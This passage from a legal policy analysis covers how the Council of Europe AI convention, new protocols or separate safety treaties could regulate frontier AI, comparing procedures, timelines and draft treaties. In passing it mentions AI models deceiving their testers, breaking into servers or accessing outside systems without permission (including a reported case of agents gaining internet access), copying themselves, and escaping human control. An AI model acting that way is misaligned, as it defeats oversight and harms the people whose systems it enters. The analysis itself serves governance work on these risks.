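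The Budapest Convention on cybercrime shows that this method can work. Since 2012 the committee of its parties has adopted guidance notes explaining how the treaty's offences apply to newer threats, including botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and ransomware. The parties did not have to amend the treaty, because spreading ransomware already involves offences it covers, such as illegal access and data interference. The AI treaty applies less clearly to frontier AI. Although a model that breaks into a server interferes with someone's privacy, one that only deceives its testers may not yet have affected anyone's rights.

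### Reports, expert advice and disputes

Article 24 lets the Conference decide the format of the Parties' reports. The Conference could use this power to write a questionnaire asking each Party which frontier developers it hosts, what tests they must run, who checks the results, and how often a model has accessed outside systems without permission. A government with no rules on frontier models would have to leave those answers blank, and the other Parties would see that.

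The drafters also "strongly encourage" Parties to invite signatories that have not ratified the treaty to share information. The United States and the United Kingdom could therefore answer the same questionnaire without becoming Parties, though neither would have to.

The Conference would need technical help to write good questions and understand the answers. Article 23(6) allows it to propose ways of engaging experts, but it must send the proposal to the Committee of Ministers. It can also hold public hearings. A standing panel that reviewed the evidence on frontier models every year would work better than occasional hearings, because a recommendation based on one year's tests could be out of date the next.

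A disagreement between Parties could also lead the Conference to issue a recommendation. Suppose one Party treats a model as exempt research although 3,000 of the developer's employees use it every day, and a neighbouring Party objects. Under Article 29, the two governments may take the matter to the Conference if both agree, but the Conference's role is purely consultative. If the first Party refuses, the neighbour could still ask the Conference for a general recommendation on what "made available" means, without naming anyone.

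### The earliest possible dates

If the fifth ratification, the last needed for entry into force, arrives on 15 December 2026, the Council of Europe's treaty text determines the calendar from then on. That date is optimistic, since only the EU and Bosnia and Herzegovina had ratified by early November.

| Date | Event | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | Fifth ratification (assumed) | Article 30(3) |
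| 15 March 2027 | The three-month waiting period ends | Article 30(3) |
| 1 April 2027 | The convention enters into force for the first five Parties | Article 30(3) |
| By 1 April 2028 | The Conference adopts its rules of procedure | Article 23(4) |
| By 1 April 2029 | The first five Parties submit their first reports | Article 24(1) |

States that join later have a later deadline for their first report. For example, a state that ratified on 15 June 2027 would become a Party on 1 October 2027 and have to submit its first report by 1 October 2029.

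No article sets a date for the Conference's first meeting, although it will presumably have to meet before April 2028 to adopt its rules. The Secretary General of the Council of Europe must convene it if a majority of the Parties, three governments out of five, ask. The Parties could then discuss frontier models in 2027 and exchange information about them under Article 23(2)(d), without waiting for the formal reports. If they wait, there may be no systematic account of how they regulate frontier developers until 2029.

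### Amending the convention

An amendment could create the duties that a recommendation cannot. Article 28 sets out the procedure:

1. A Party, the Committee of Ministers or the Conference proposes an amendment, and the Secretary General sends it to the Parties.
2. If the proposal came from a Party or the Committee of Ministers, the Conference gives its opinion.
3. The Committee of Ministers considers the proposal and may approve it.
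4. Every Party must accept the approved text. It enters into force thirty days after the last one has done so.

At the third step, governments that have not joined the convention could reject an amendment to it, because all 46 member states of the Council of Europe sit on the Committee of Ministers, whether or not they are Parties. Canada and Japan are not member states, so they would have no vote there even if they became Parties. As a Party, either could still stop the amendment at the fourth step by withholding its acceptance.

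Unanimous acceptance becomes harder as more states join a treaty. Suppose each Party has a 90 percent chance of accepting an amendment within three years, independently of the others. With five Parties, the chance that all accept is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. With thirty, it is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. The 90 percent figure is invented, and real governments influence one another, but an election or a crowded parliamentary timetable in one country can delay the amendment for every Party.

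The Parties would therefore find it easiest to amend the convention early, while there are few of them. But the EU, where Mistral is based, may be the only one of the first Parties to host a leading frontier developer. Strict new duties could also make the United Kingdom or the United States less likely to ratify, because a state that joined later would have to accept the amended text.

In paragraph 149 of the explanatory report, the drafters reserved Article 28 primarily for "relatively minor changes of a procedural and technical character". Adding safety obligations would be a larger change, and the drafters thought major changes could be made through amending protocols.

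### How the Council of Europe makes a protocol

The convention's final clauses contain no procedure for adopting a protocol. Article 23(2)(b) provides only for the Parties to consider the convention's "possible supplementation". By contrast, Article 31 of the Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's 1997 treaty on human rights and biomedicine, expressly allows protocols that develop its principles in specific fields.

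The AI convention's lack of a clause like Oviedo's is not a serious obstacle, because states can always conclude another treaty. The Budapest Convention has no such clause either, yet its parties have negotiated two protocols. Its provision for the parties to consider its "supplementation" is worded almost identically to the AI convention's.

Under the Council's ordinary procedure, the Committee of Ministers gives a group of government experts a mandate to negotiate. The Parliamentary Assembly, or PACE, must give its opinion on the draft before the Committee can adopt it. The Committee then opens the text for signature, which requires two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members. If all 46 governments voted, a protocol would need 31 votes. The 27 EU countries could block it together but would need four others to pass it. Each state would then decide whether to join.

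The AI convention took this route. The Assembly had called for a binding instrument, as it recalled in its opinion on the draft, and negotiators had a first text by June 2022. The Committee of Ministers adopted the final text on 17 May 2024, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). Drafting took almost two years, after an earlier committee had studied the options.

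The Parties could add safety obligations through an amending protocol or an additional protocol. An amending protocol changes the original treaty, so it normally needs the consent of all or nearly all the Parties. An additional protocol leaves the original text unchanged and adds duties only for states that choose to accept them. Safety obligations for frontier models would almost certainly require an additional protocol, because too many states have no frontier developer and little reason to act quickly.

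Under the Council of Europe's usual clauses, a state can join an additional protocol only if it has joined the main treaty or does so at the same time. A government therefore could not accept the safety rules without also accepting the human-rights convention. China did not take part in the negotiations, so it could join only once the convention is in force, and only if every existing Party agreed to invite it. Negotiators could still open the protocol to more states, since the convention does not forbid it.

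The Council of Europe still adds protocols to its existing treaties. It has opened for signature a protocol to its 2005 Warsaw Convention on money laundering and terrorist financing (Council of Europe, 2026). The protocol strengthens the authorities' power to confiscate criminal assets, including crypto-assets. Eight member states, including the United Kingdom, and the EU signed it at the opening ceremony. The update came more than twenty years after the convention, which predates crypto-assets.

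### Four protocols and what set their pace

Older protocols give a better idea of how long a frontier-AI protocol might take. Three of the four in the table come from the Council of Europe. The fourth is the Montreal Protocol, the usual example of a protocol that added strict duties to an earlier framework treaty, in this case a UN treaty on the ozone layer.

| Protocol | Opened for signature | Entered into force | Parties or ratifications |
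|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol to the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | 16 September 1987 | 1 January 1989 | 198 |
| Protocol to the Oviedo Convention banning human cloning | 12 January 1998 | 1 March 2001 | 24 |
| Protocol amending Convention 108 on data protection | 10 October 2018 | Not by the start of 2025 | A little over 30 at the start of 2025 |
| Second protocol to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime | 12 May 2022 | Not by the start of 2025 | 2 at the start of 2025 (Serbia and Japan) |

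The cloning protocol shows how fast the Council can write a treaty when something alarms its members. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep, in February 1997, and the protocol opened for signature eleven months later. It contains one short prohibition, on creating a human being genetically identical to another. No industry depended on human cloning, and no government wanted to defend it. The negotiators also avoided an argument by letting each country define "human being" in its own law.

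A ban on building superintelligent AI could be just as short. But several of the world's richest companies are trying to build very capable systems, and if each country could write its own definition of superintelligence, the countries hosting those companies could choose one that excludes their systems.

The cloning protocol also has fairly few parties. The United Kingdom and Germany have outlawed the practice it bans, but they cannot join because they have never signed the Oviedo Convention, for reasons unrelated to cloning. A government willing to regulate frontier models could likewise be unable to join a protocol on them if it rejected the AI convention over some other provision.

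The second cybercrime protocol is closer to what a frontier-AI protocol would involve. It lets police in one country request subscriber data directly from a company in another, so it affects private firms, privacy law and criminal procedure. Negotiations lasted from 2017 to 2021. More than twenty states signed on the first day, but by the start of 2025 only two had ratified it, out of the five required. Governments first had to change their own laws, and EU members needed authorisation from the EU. Duties to test, report and admit inspectors in a frontier-AI protocol would raise similar problems.

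The data-protection protocol was slow for a different reason. It amends Convention 108, so it originally needed every party to ratify it. The negotiators added a fallback that would let it enter into force with 38 ratifications after five years. More than six years after it opened for signature, it still had fewer than 38. This is a strong argument against amending the AI convention to cover frontier models.

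The Montreal Protocol was much faster, partly because of its design. It could enter into force only once ratified by states accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controls, so governments knew they would not be acting alone. Parties also had to restrict trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which made it costly not to join. Once a chemical is listed, the parties can tighten its limits by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developed and most of the developing countries voting. The change then binds all parties without new ratifications.

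Circumstances also helped. Scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, few companies made the chemicals, and substitutes could be developed. Frontier AI also has few producers, but nobody has found a substitute for a very capable model, and experts still disagree about the size of the danger.

Two of the four protocols opened for signature before their parent treaties were in force. The Montreal Protocol opened a year before the Vienna Convention took effect, and the cloning protocol opened almost two years before the Oviedo Convention took effect. Governments that want a frontier-AI protocol therefore don't have to wait for the fifth ratification, the first Conference of the Parties or the reports due in 2029.

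If the Committee of Ministers gave a mandate in January 2027 and drafting took as long as it did for the AI convention, the protocol could open for signature around the beginning of 2029. It would enter into force in 2030 if states ratified it at the pace of the Montreal Protocol, or in 2032 at the pace of the cloning protocol. Waiting for the first national reports before giving a mandate would push both dates back by more than two years. By the time the protocol took effect, the models that prompted the negotiation would be long obsolete, so the text would have to work for systems its drafters had never seen.

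### What a frontier-AI protocol would need

The protocol would first have to say which models it covers. A threshold of computing power is easy to check, but it misses smaller models with dangerous abilities. Suppose one developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and another uses that model's answers to train a smaller one with 2 × 10²⁵. The smaller model might be nearly as good at breaking into networks, yet a threshold of 10²⁶ would not cover it. The protocol could cover any model that exceeds a computing threshold or shows dangerous abilities in testing. It would also have to cover models that a company keeps for its own use.

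Both figures would soon be out of date. The Parties could follow the Montreal Protocol by putting the numbers in an annex and letting a large majority adjust them. Governments might resist being outvoted, but the majority could change only the numbers, not the kinds of duty.

Evaluations would have to happen at more than one point. Nobody can test a model before training it, so the check before training would be a review of the developer's plan. The developer would predict the model's abilities from earlier and smaller models, show that its security was adequate for those abilities, and name the test results that would make it stop training. It would test the model at intervals during training. If a half-trained model passed a hacking test that the developer had expected only the finished model to pass, training would pause until security was strong enough for the model's abilities. Further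 tests would come before the company's own staff began using the model and again before its release.

The protocol would have to state that its duties apply despite two clauses of the convention. Article 3(3) exempts most of the work before release, and Article 3(1)(b) lets a Party choose other measures for private companies. The Parties could include such a statement because an additional protocol creates its own duties.

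The definition of a reportable incident needs to include near misses, such as the internet access that OpenAI's agents gained in May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. For companies, the deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice would be a reasonable starting point. The protocol would also require governments to warn each other by a set deadline, rather than "as appropriate", as Article 25(2) now says.

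The Council of Europe already carries out inspections in another field. Under a 1987 treaty, its Committee for the Prevention of Torture can visit any place where a public authority holds people in custody. Governments agree to these visits in advance and can object to a particular one only in exceptional circumstances, on grounds such as national defence or public safety. The committee's reports stay confidential unless the government agrees to publish them or refuses to co-operate. A similar committee could visit frontier developers, look at test results and check that test environments are isolated. Prisons belong to the state, though, while a laboratory's owners will worry about trade secrets. Keeping the reports confidential would help with that but somewhat reduce public scrutiny.

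Finally, each government would need the power to halt a training run, an internal deployment or a release. The EU can already restrict or withdraw a model on its market, but power over models that are not on any market would be new. A regulator would have to be able to act within hours, and a court could review the order afterwards. The protocol should probably also make withdrawal harder. A Party can leave the convention on little more than three months' notice, so a government could leave to escape an unwelcome inspection.

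### Which parts fit the convention's purpose?

The convention is limited to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and paragraph 5 of its explanatory report states that it does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI. A protocol could go beyond the convention's scope, but the further it went, the less reason the Parties would have to attach it to this convention.

| Element | What it could build on | Fit |
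|---|---|---|
| Definition of covered models | Article 2, and the freedom to set categories of risk under Article 16 | Good |
| Tests before release | Article 16(2)(g) | Good |
| Review before training, tests before internal use | Article 16's aim of preventing harm | Fair; the research exemption points the other way |
| Incident reports and warnings | Articles 16(2)(e) and 25(2) | Good |
| Inspection by national authorities | Article 26 | Good |
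| Inspection by an international committee | Nothing in the convention; the torture committee is a model | Fair |
| Power to halt a release | Article 16(4), which covers only uses | Fair |
| Power to halt training | The duty to protect life | Fair |
| National quotas for chips or computing power | Nothing | Poor |
| Limits on military models | Nothing, since the Council's Statute excludes defence | None |

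Most of these obligations could be based on the right to life. The European Court of Human Rights already expects states to license and supervise dangerous industrial activities, and a protocol could extend that duty to frontier AI development. National quotas for computing power might also reduce the danger, but they would do so by managing competition between states, and governments would reasonably want to negotiate them in a forum that includes China.

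The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation, but it has written technical safety standards for decades. Under a 1964 convention, it publishes the European Pharmacopoeia, which sets binding quality standards for medicines, and its staff inspect factories that make the ingredients. It built that expertise over many years, in a field where scientists largely agree on how to test a product. Doing the same for AI would be harder, because it would have to recruit specialists in competition with the companies they would be inspecting, and the tests for AI are still immature.

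### What the Council of Europe has proposed so far

As of early November 2026, no Council of Europe body appears to have proposed a protocol on frontier AI. The closest text is the Parliamentary Assembly's resolution *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence*, adopted on 24 June 2026. The Assembly warns that new developments could lead to a "super" AI that surpasses human abilities and escapes human control, "with disastrous consequences". It calls on governments to consider "clear red lines" for certain technologies and a moratorium on developing super AI. It also asks them to reflect on regulating AI built for national security and defence, which the convention leaves out or makes optional.

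These are requests to think about the subject, and the Assembly cannot oblige any government to act on them. It does not define super AI or suggest which red lines to draw. Most of the resolution concerns disinformation, bias and Europe's dependence on foreign technology, and the Assembly also asks for fewer barriers to innovation and more tolerance of controlled risk-taking. For oversight, it looks beyond the Council of Europe and calls on all states to consider a new multilateral body dedicated to AI. For the convention, it asks only for ratification and better co-ordination between the signatories.

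The rest of the Council of Europe has been working on other aspects of AI. The news items on its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* page for September and early October 2026 concern workers, discrimination and education. If there is a further binding instrument, it may address systemic harm first. The Assembly's resolution welcomes a feasibility study, already under way, on a possible legal instrument against foreign information manipulation, including disinformation. Such an instrument could supply some of the detail that Article 5 lacks on covert interference in elections, but it would not cover AI that helps people build weapons or the loss of control over AI.

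## Would a separate AI safety treaty do better?

A protocol to the convention could not cover military models, and China could not join it without also joining the convention. Governments could avoid both problems by negotiating a separate treaty on dangerous AI. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several such treaties since 2023, and the drafts differ on how much frontier development to allow.

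### Where to draw the line

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed these drafts and then added their own. Scholefield and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit.

Most of the proposals set a threshold of computing power, as the EU's AI Act does. More computing power tends to produce a more capable model, and governments can track it because the chips come from few suppliers. But the proposals' lowest thresholds differ by a factor of up to 10,000. The table compares drafts by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, by Tolga Bilge, by Robert Trager and colleagues, and by the campaign group PauseAI.

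| Proposal | Threshold in training operations | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | International regulation |
| Miotti and Wasil, second threshold | 10²⁴ | Only a multinational consortium may develop the model |
| Bilge | 10²³ | Only a joint international laboratory may develop the model |
| Bilge, second threshold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Nobody may develop the model |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | The developer needs a licence |
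| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | An international agency regulates the model |

The lowest figure is close to outside estimates for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, so that rule would cover a great many developers. Any fixed number also becomes too lenient as better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power, so Miotti and Wasil would have governments review their proposed figure at least once a year.

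Drafters also disagree about the burden of proof. Luca Righetti, another researcher in the review, recommends tests that would persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause. One of his examples is a randomised trial of whether beginners could make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would require the developer to show that its model is safe, though they admit that nobody can yet do this fully.

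Hong and colleagues' 2025 laboratory trial, which found no clear advantage for beginners who used AI, would lead to different decisions under the two approaches. The result gave no reason to pause the models under Righetti's approach, but it would not have cleared them under Miotti and Wasil's, because the trial was too small to rule out substantial help.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would allow frontier development as long as outsiders could check it. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set a computing threshold and revise it. The proposal names no figure. Above the threshold:

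- Institutes or other public bodies would test each model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers.
- Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and how it manages risk.
- Cloud companies would check who their customers are and report how much computing power they use.
- Governments would track chips through sales records, customs data, remote monitoring and inspections.

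The treaty would apply to civilian and military models, whether a company or a government built them. Unlike several earlier drafts, it would not exempt an international research laboratory.

The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk from loss of control, other malfunctions or malicious use. If they determine that it does, the member states must ensure that development pauses. An unclear test result might leave an institute unable to reach either conclusion, and the treaty would need to state whether training continues in the meantime. Such results could be common, since Scholefield and colleagues describe evaluation as an immature science.

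The institutes could also ask for a safety case showing that risk stays below a stated level. The US nuclear regulator, for example, aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per year, but nobody can calculate a comparable figure for the chance of losing control of a frontier model.

Trust between governments is a further difficulty. Institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in their own country, so Scholefield and colleagues expect them to recognise one another's results. The United States would have to accept China's tests of Chinese models, and vice versa. Inspectors could check how much computing power a data centre had used, but this would not show whether an institute had tested a model honestly.

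### A cap on training and a call for red lines

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, published a much stricter draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Anyone with more than a small number of advanced chips would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The draft would also ban research that would bring superintelligence closer, but people could keep using existing models.

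Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or twenty times the cap. The draft would therefore stop frontier training. A cap avoids the problem of unclear tests because inspectors only have to measure computing power, not what a model can do. The ban on research would be much harder to verify, because a few people can work on an algorithm without a large data centre. The MIRI researchers acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

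The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, is less specific. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, with robust enforcement. The organisers suggested examples, such as AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, and systems that copy themselves without permission, but left the choice to governments. Some of these would fit easily into a human-rights treaty. Article 16(4) of the convention already requires each Party to consider banning certain uses, but each Party decides for itself.

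| | The convention | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | MIRI draft | Red lines call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it regulates | AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Development of models above a threshold, including military ones | Large training runs and research toward superintelligence | Uses and behaviours that governments agree to forbid |
| Threshold | None | Computing power, at a level the institutes set | 10²⁴ operations | For governments to decide |
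| Verification | Parties' own reports and national oversight bodies | Public testing, audits, chip tracking and inspections | Chip tracking and monitored facilities | For governments to decide |
| Enforcement | No penalties and no power to halt a model | Member states must pause a model that poses unacceptable risk | A ban, with protective measures against violators | Demanded, but not specified |
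| Membership | Mainly European, with some other states | Must include the United States and China | A coalition led by the United States and China | All states |

### An agreed text against a better design

Both draft treaties are better designed than the convention for dealing with catastrophic risk. The convention's main advantage is that governments have already agreed on its text. Rotenberg's Center for AI and Digital Policy campaigns for governments to ratify it, and the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly asked for the same in June 2026. The convention also has staff, because Article 23(5) assigns the Council of Europe's existing secretariat to help the Parties. A new treaty would have to create its own organisation or persuade an existing one to do this work.

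José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, legal scholars whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, give a more general reason to prefer a framework convention. They worry that a separate treaty for each AI problem would fragment the law. The convention they propose would list the expected protocols at the start, set a timetable for negotiating them, specify how to verify compliance, and offer market access to states that join. The Council of Europe's convention does none of this, so their argument supports a framework convention on AI, but not clearly this one.

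A separate safety treaty also raises a rights concern, because it would give governments power to search cloud customers' records, enter company premises and stop research. A government could abuse these powers, for instance by using a safety inspection against a company that hosts its critics. Safety rules attached to a human-rights treaty would at least start from the principle that such powers need limits.

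Druzin and colleagues object that the convention does not specifically address existential risk. Scholefield and colleagues include the convention among recent initiatives that many researchers consider insufficient. It has no international verification, and states have been slow to ratify it.

A new treaty might be no faster, however. Governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has international inspections, for more than a decade, and it then took four years to enter into force. A treaty between two states can be quicker but still take years. The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating over intermediate-range missiles in 1981 and signed their treaty in December 1987. It took effect the following June, with inspections on both sides, but missiles are easier to count than computing operations.

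Some researchers think both routes are unrealistic for now. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick expect short-term progress to come from non-binding agreements, with different states joining different initiatives. Huw Roberts and colleagues also favor strengthening existing institutions. This is a fair description of current talks, but non-binding agreements would leave a government free to drop its safety measures as soon as a competitor moved ahead.

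### How China could join the convention

Article 31 sets out how a state that took no part in the negotiations can join. For China, the steps would be:

1. The convention enters into force.
2. The Committee of Ministers consults the Parties, and every one of them consents to inviting China.
3. The Committee votes for the invitation by its usual two-thirds majority, with every Party that sits on it in favour.
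4. China accepts, and the convention binds it after a waiting period of about three months.

Any Party could block this at the second step without giving a reason. A reluctant government could easily cite the preamble, which refers to extending co-operation to states "that share the same values". Even if China joined, its position would be weak, because Article 23(8) lets the Committee of Ministers, where China would have no vote, end its relations with a non-European Party over serious violations of human rights. Chinese leaders have little reason to accept these terms in a treaty that would not bind the United States unless it ratified too.

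The same procedure applies to India, Brazil and every country in Africa. None of them was among the eleven states from outside the Council of Europe that took part in the negotiations. Seven of those were in the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay), and the other four were Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) more broadly criticizes AI rules that spread without the involvement of most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Its examples include the AI principles of the OECD, from which the convention takes its definition of AI. A treaty negotiated only between the United States and China would have the same problem, although it would include the countries with the most advanced models.

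### The US–China dialogue

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, after President Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are almost identical except that the Americans call AI "super intelligence".

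On 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen and called for closer co-ordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, as Xinhua reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

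Bessent said after the talks that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. This would matter a great deal because the convention excludes defence. But no written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

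The governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, had led the September round. The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

The US-China talks on AI address frontier risk more directly than the convention does, and they involve the two countries that matter most for it. But so far they have imposed no duties on developers. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on those requirements would go further than exchanging best practices and could become the core of a treaty.

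The politics are difficult. The dialogue grew out of trade talks, and the governments are also arguing over American limits on chip exports, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes. That dispute could interrupt the work on safety. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Some American politicians disagree, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress who wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But while Trump's opposition continues, governments are very unlikely to agree on red lines by the end of 2026.

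### The United Nations

When a reporter asked whether China's dialogue with Washington was a sufficient framework for global AI governance, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that China supports the UN as the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Every member state can take part in the dialogue, which solves the membership problem. But neither body can impose rules, and their mandate covers only non-military AI. The panel may still help, because governments will struggle to set a shared threshold for a danger if they disagree about its size.

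Governments are discussing military AI separately. China and the Netherlands issued a joint statement supporting international governance of military AI and a role for the UN, according to elbalad.news' *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. The Netherlands would also matter to any treaty that relied on tracking chips, because manufacturers need machines from the Dutch company ASML to produce the most advanced chips.

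### Could two treaties divide the work?

Governments could use a safety treaty for the development of frontier models and the convention for what people do with AI afterwards. Suppose Canada has joined both and applies Chapters II to VI of the convention to companies, and the safety treaty follows the conditional model with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A Canadian developer starts a training run of 4 × 10²⁵ operations.

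The safety treaty has most of its effect during training. The cloud provider reports the training run, and Canada's institute tests the half-finished model and finds that it can break into well-defended networks. The government orders a pause until the developer has improved its security. The convention would probably have required none of this, because its research exemption would have covered the training.

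After a further round of tests, the developer releases the model, and an employer uses it to sort job applications. If the employer's program treats older applicants unfairly, the institute is unlikely to halt the frontier model for that reason. The convention was written for this kind of case, and its rules on equality, risk management and complaints apply. Scholefield and colleagues also leave labour-market harms out of their treaty, so any international response to those harms would have to come from elsewhere.

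The division works less well for the safety measures themselves. Suppose Canadian officials use an AI program to search cloud customers' records for unreported training runs. The program wrongly flags a hospital's research group, and the cloud provider cuts off the group's access. The conditional treaty gives the group no way to complain. The convention might, because a public authority is using AI in a way that affects people. But Canada could classify the search as a national-security activity and decline to apply the convention to it. If officials had searched the records by hand, the convention would not apply, since it covers only AI activities, and the group would depend on Canadian law.

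The two treaties could legally coexist. Article 27 lets Parties go on applying agreements they have "already concluded" on the same matters, as long as they respect the convention's object and purpose. If a later safety treaty conflicted with the convention, the general rule is that the safety treaty would prevail between states that had joined both. But the safety treaty's negotiators could not rely on the convention to protect rights, so they would have to write limits on searches, and a right to challenge a search, into the safety treaty itself.
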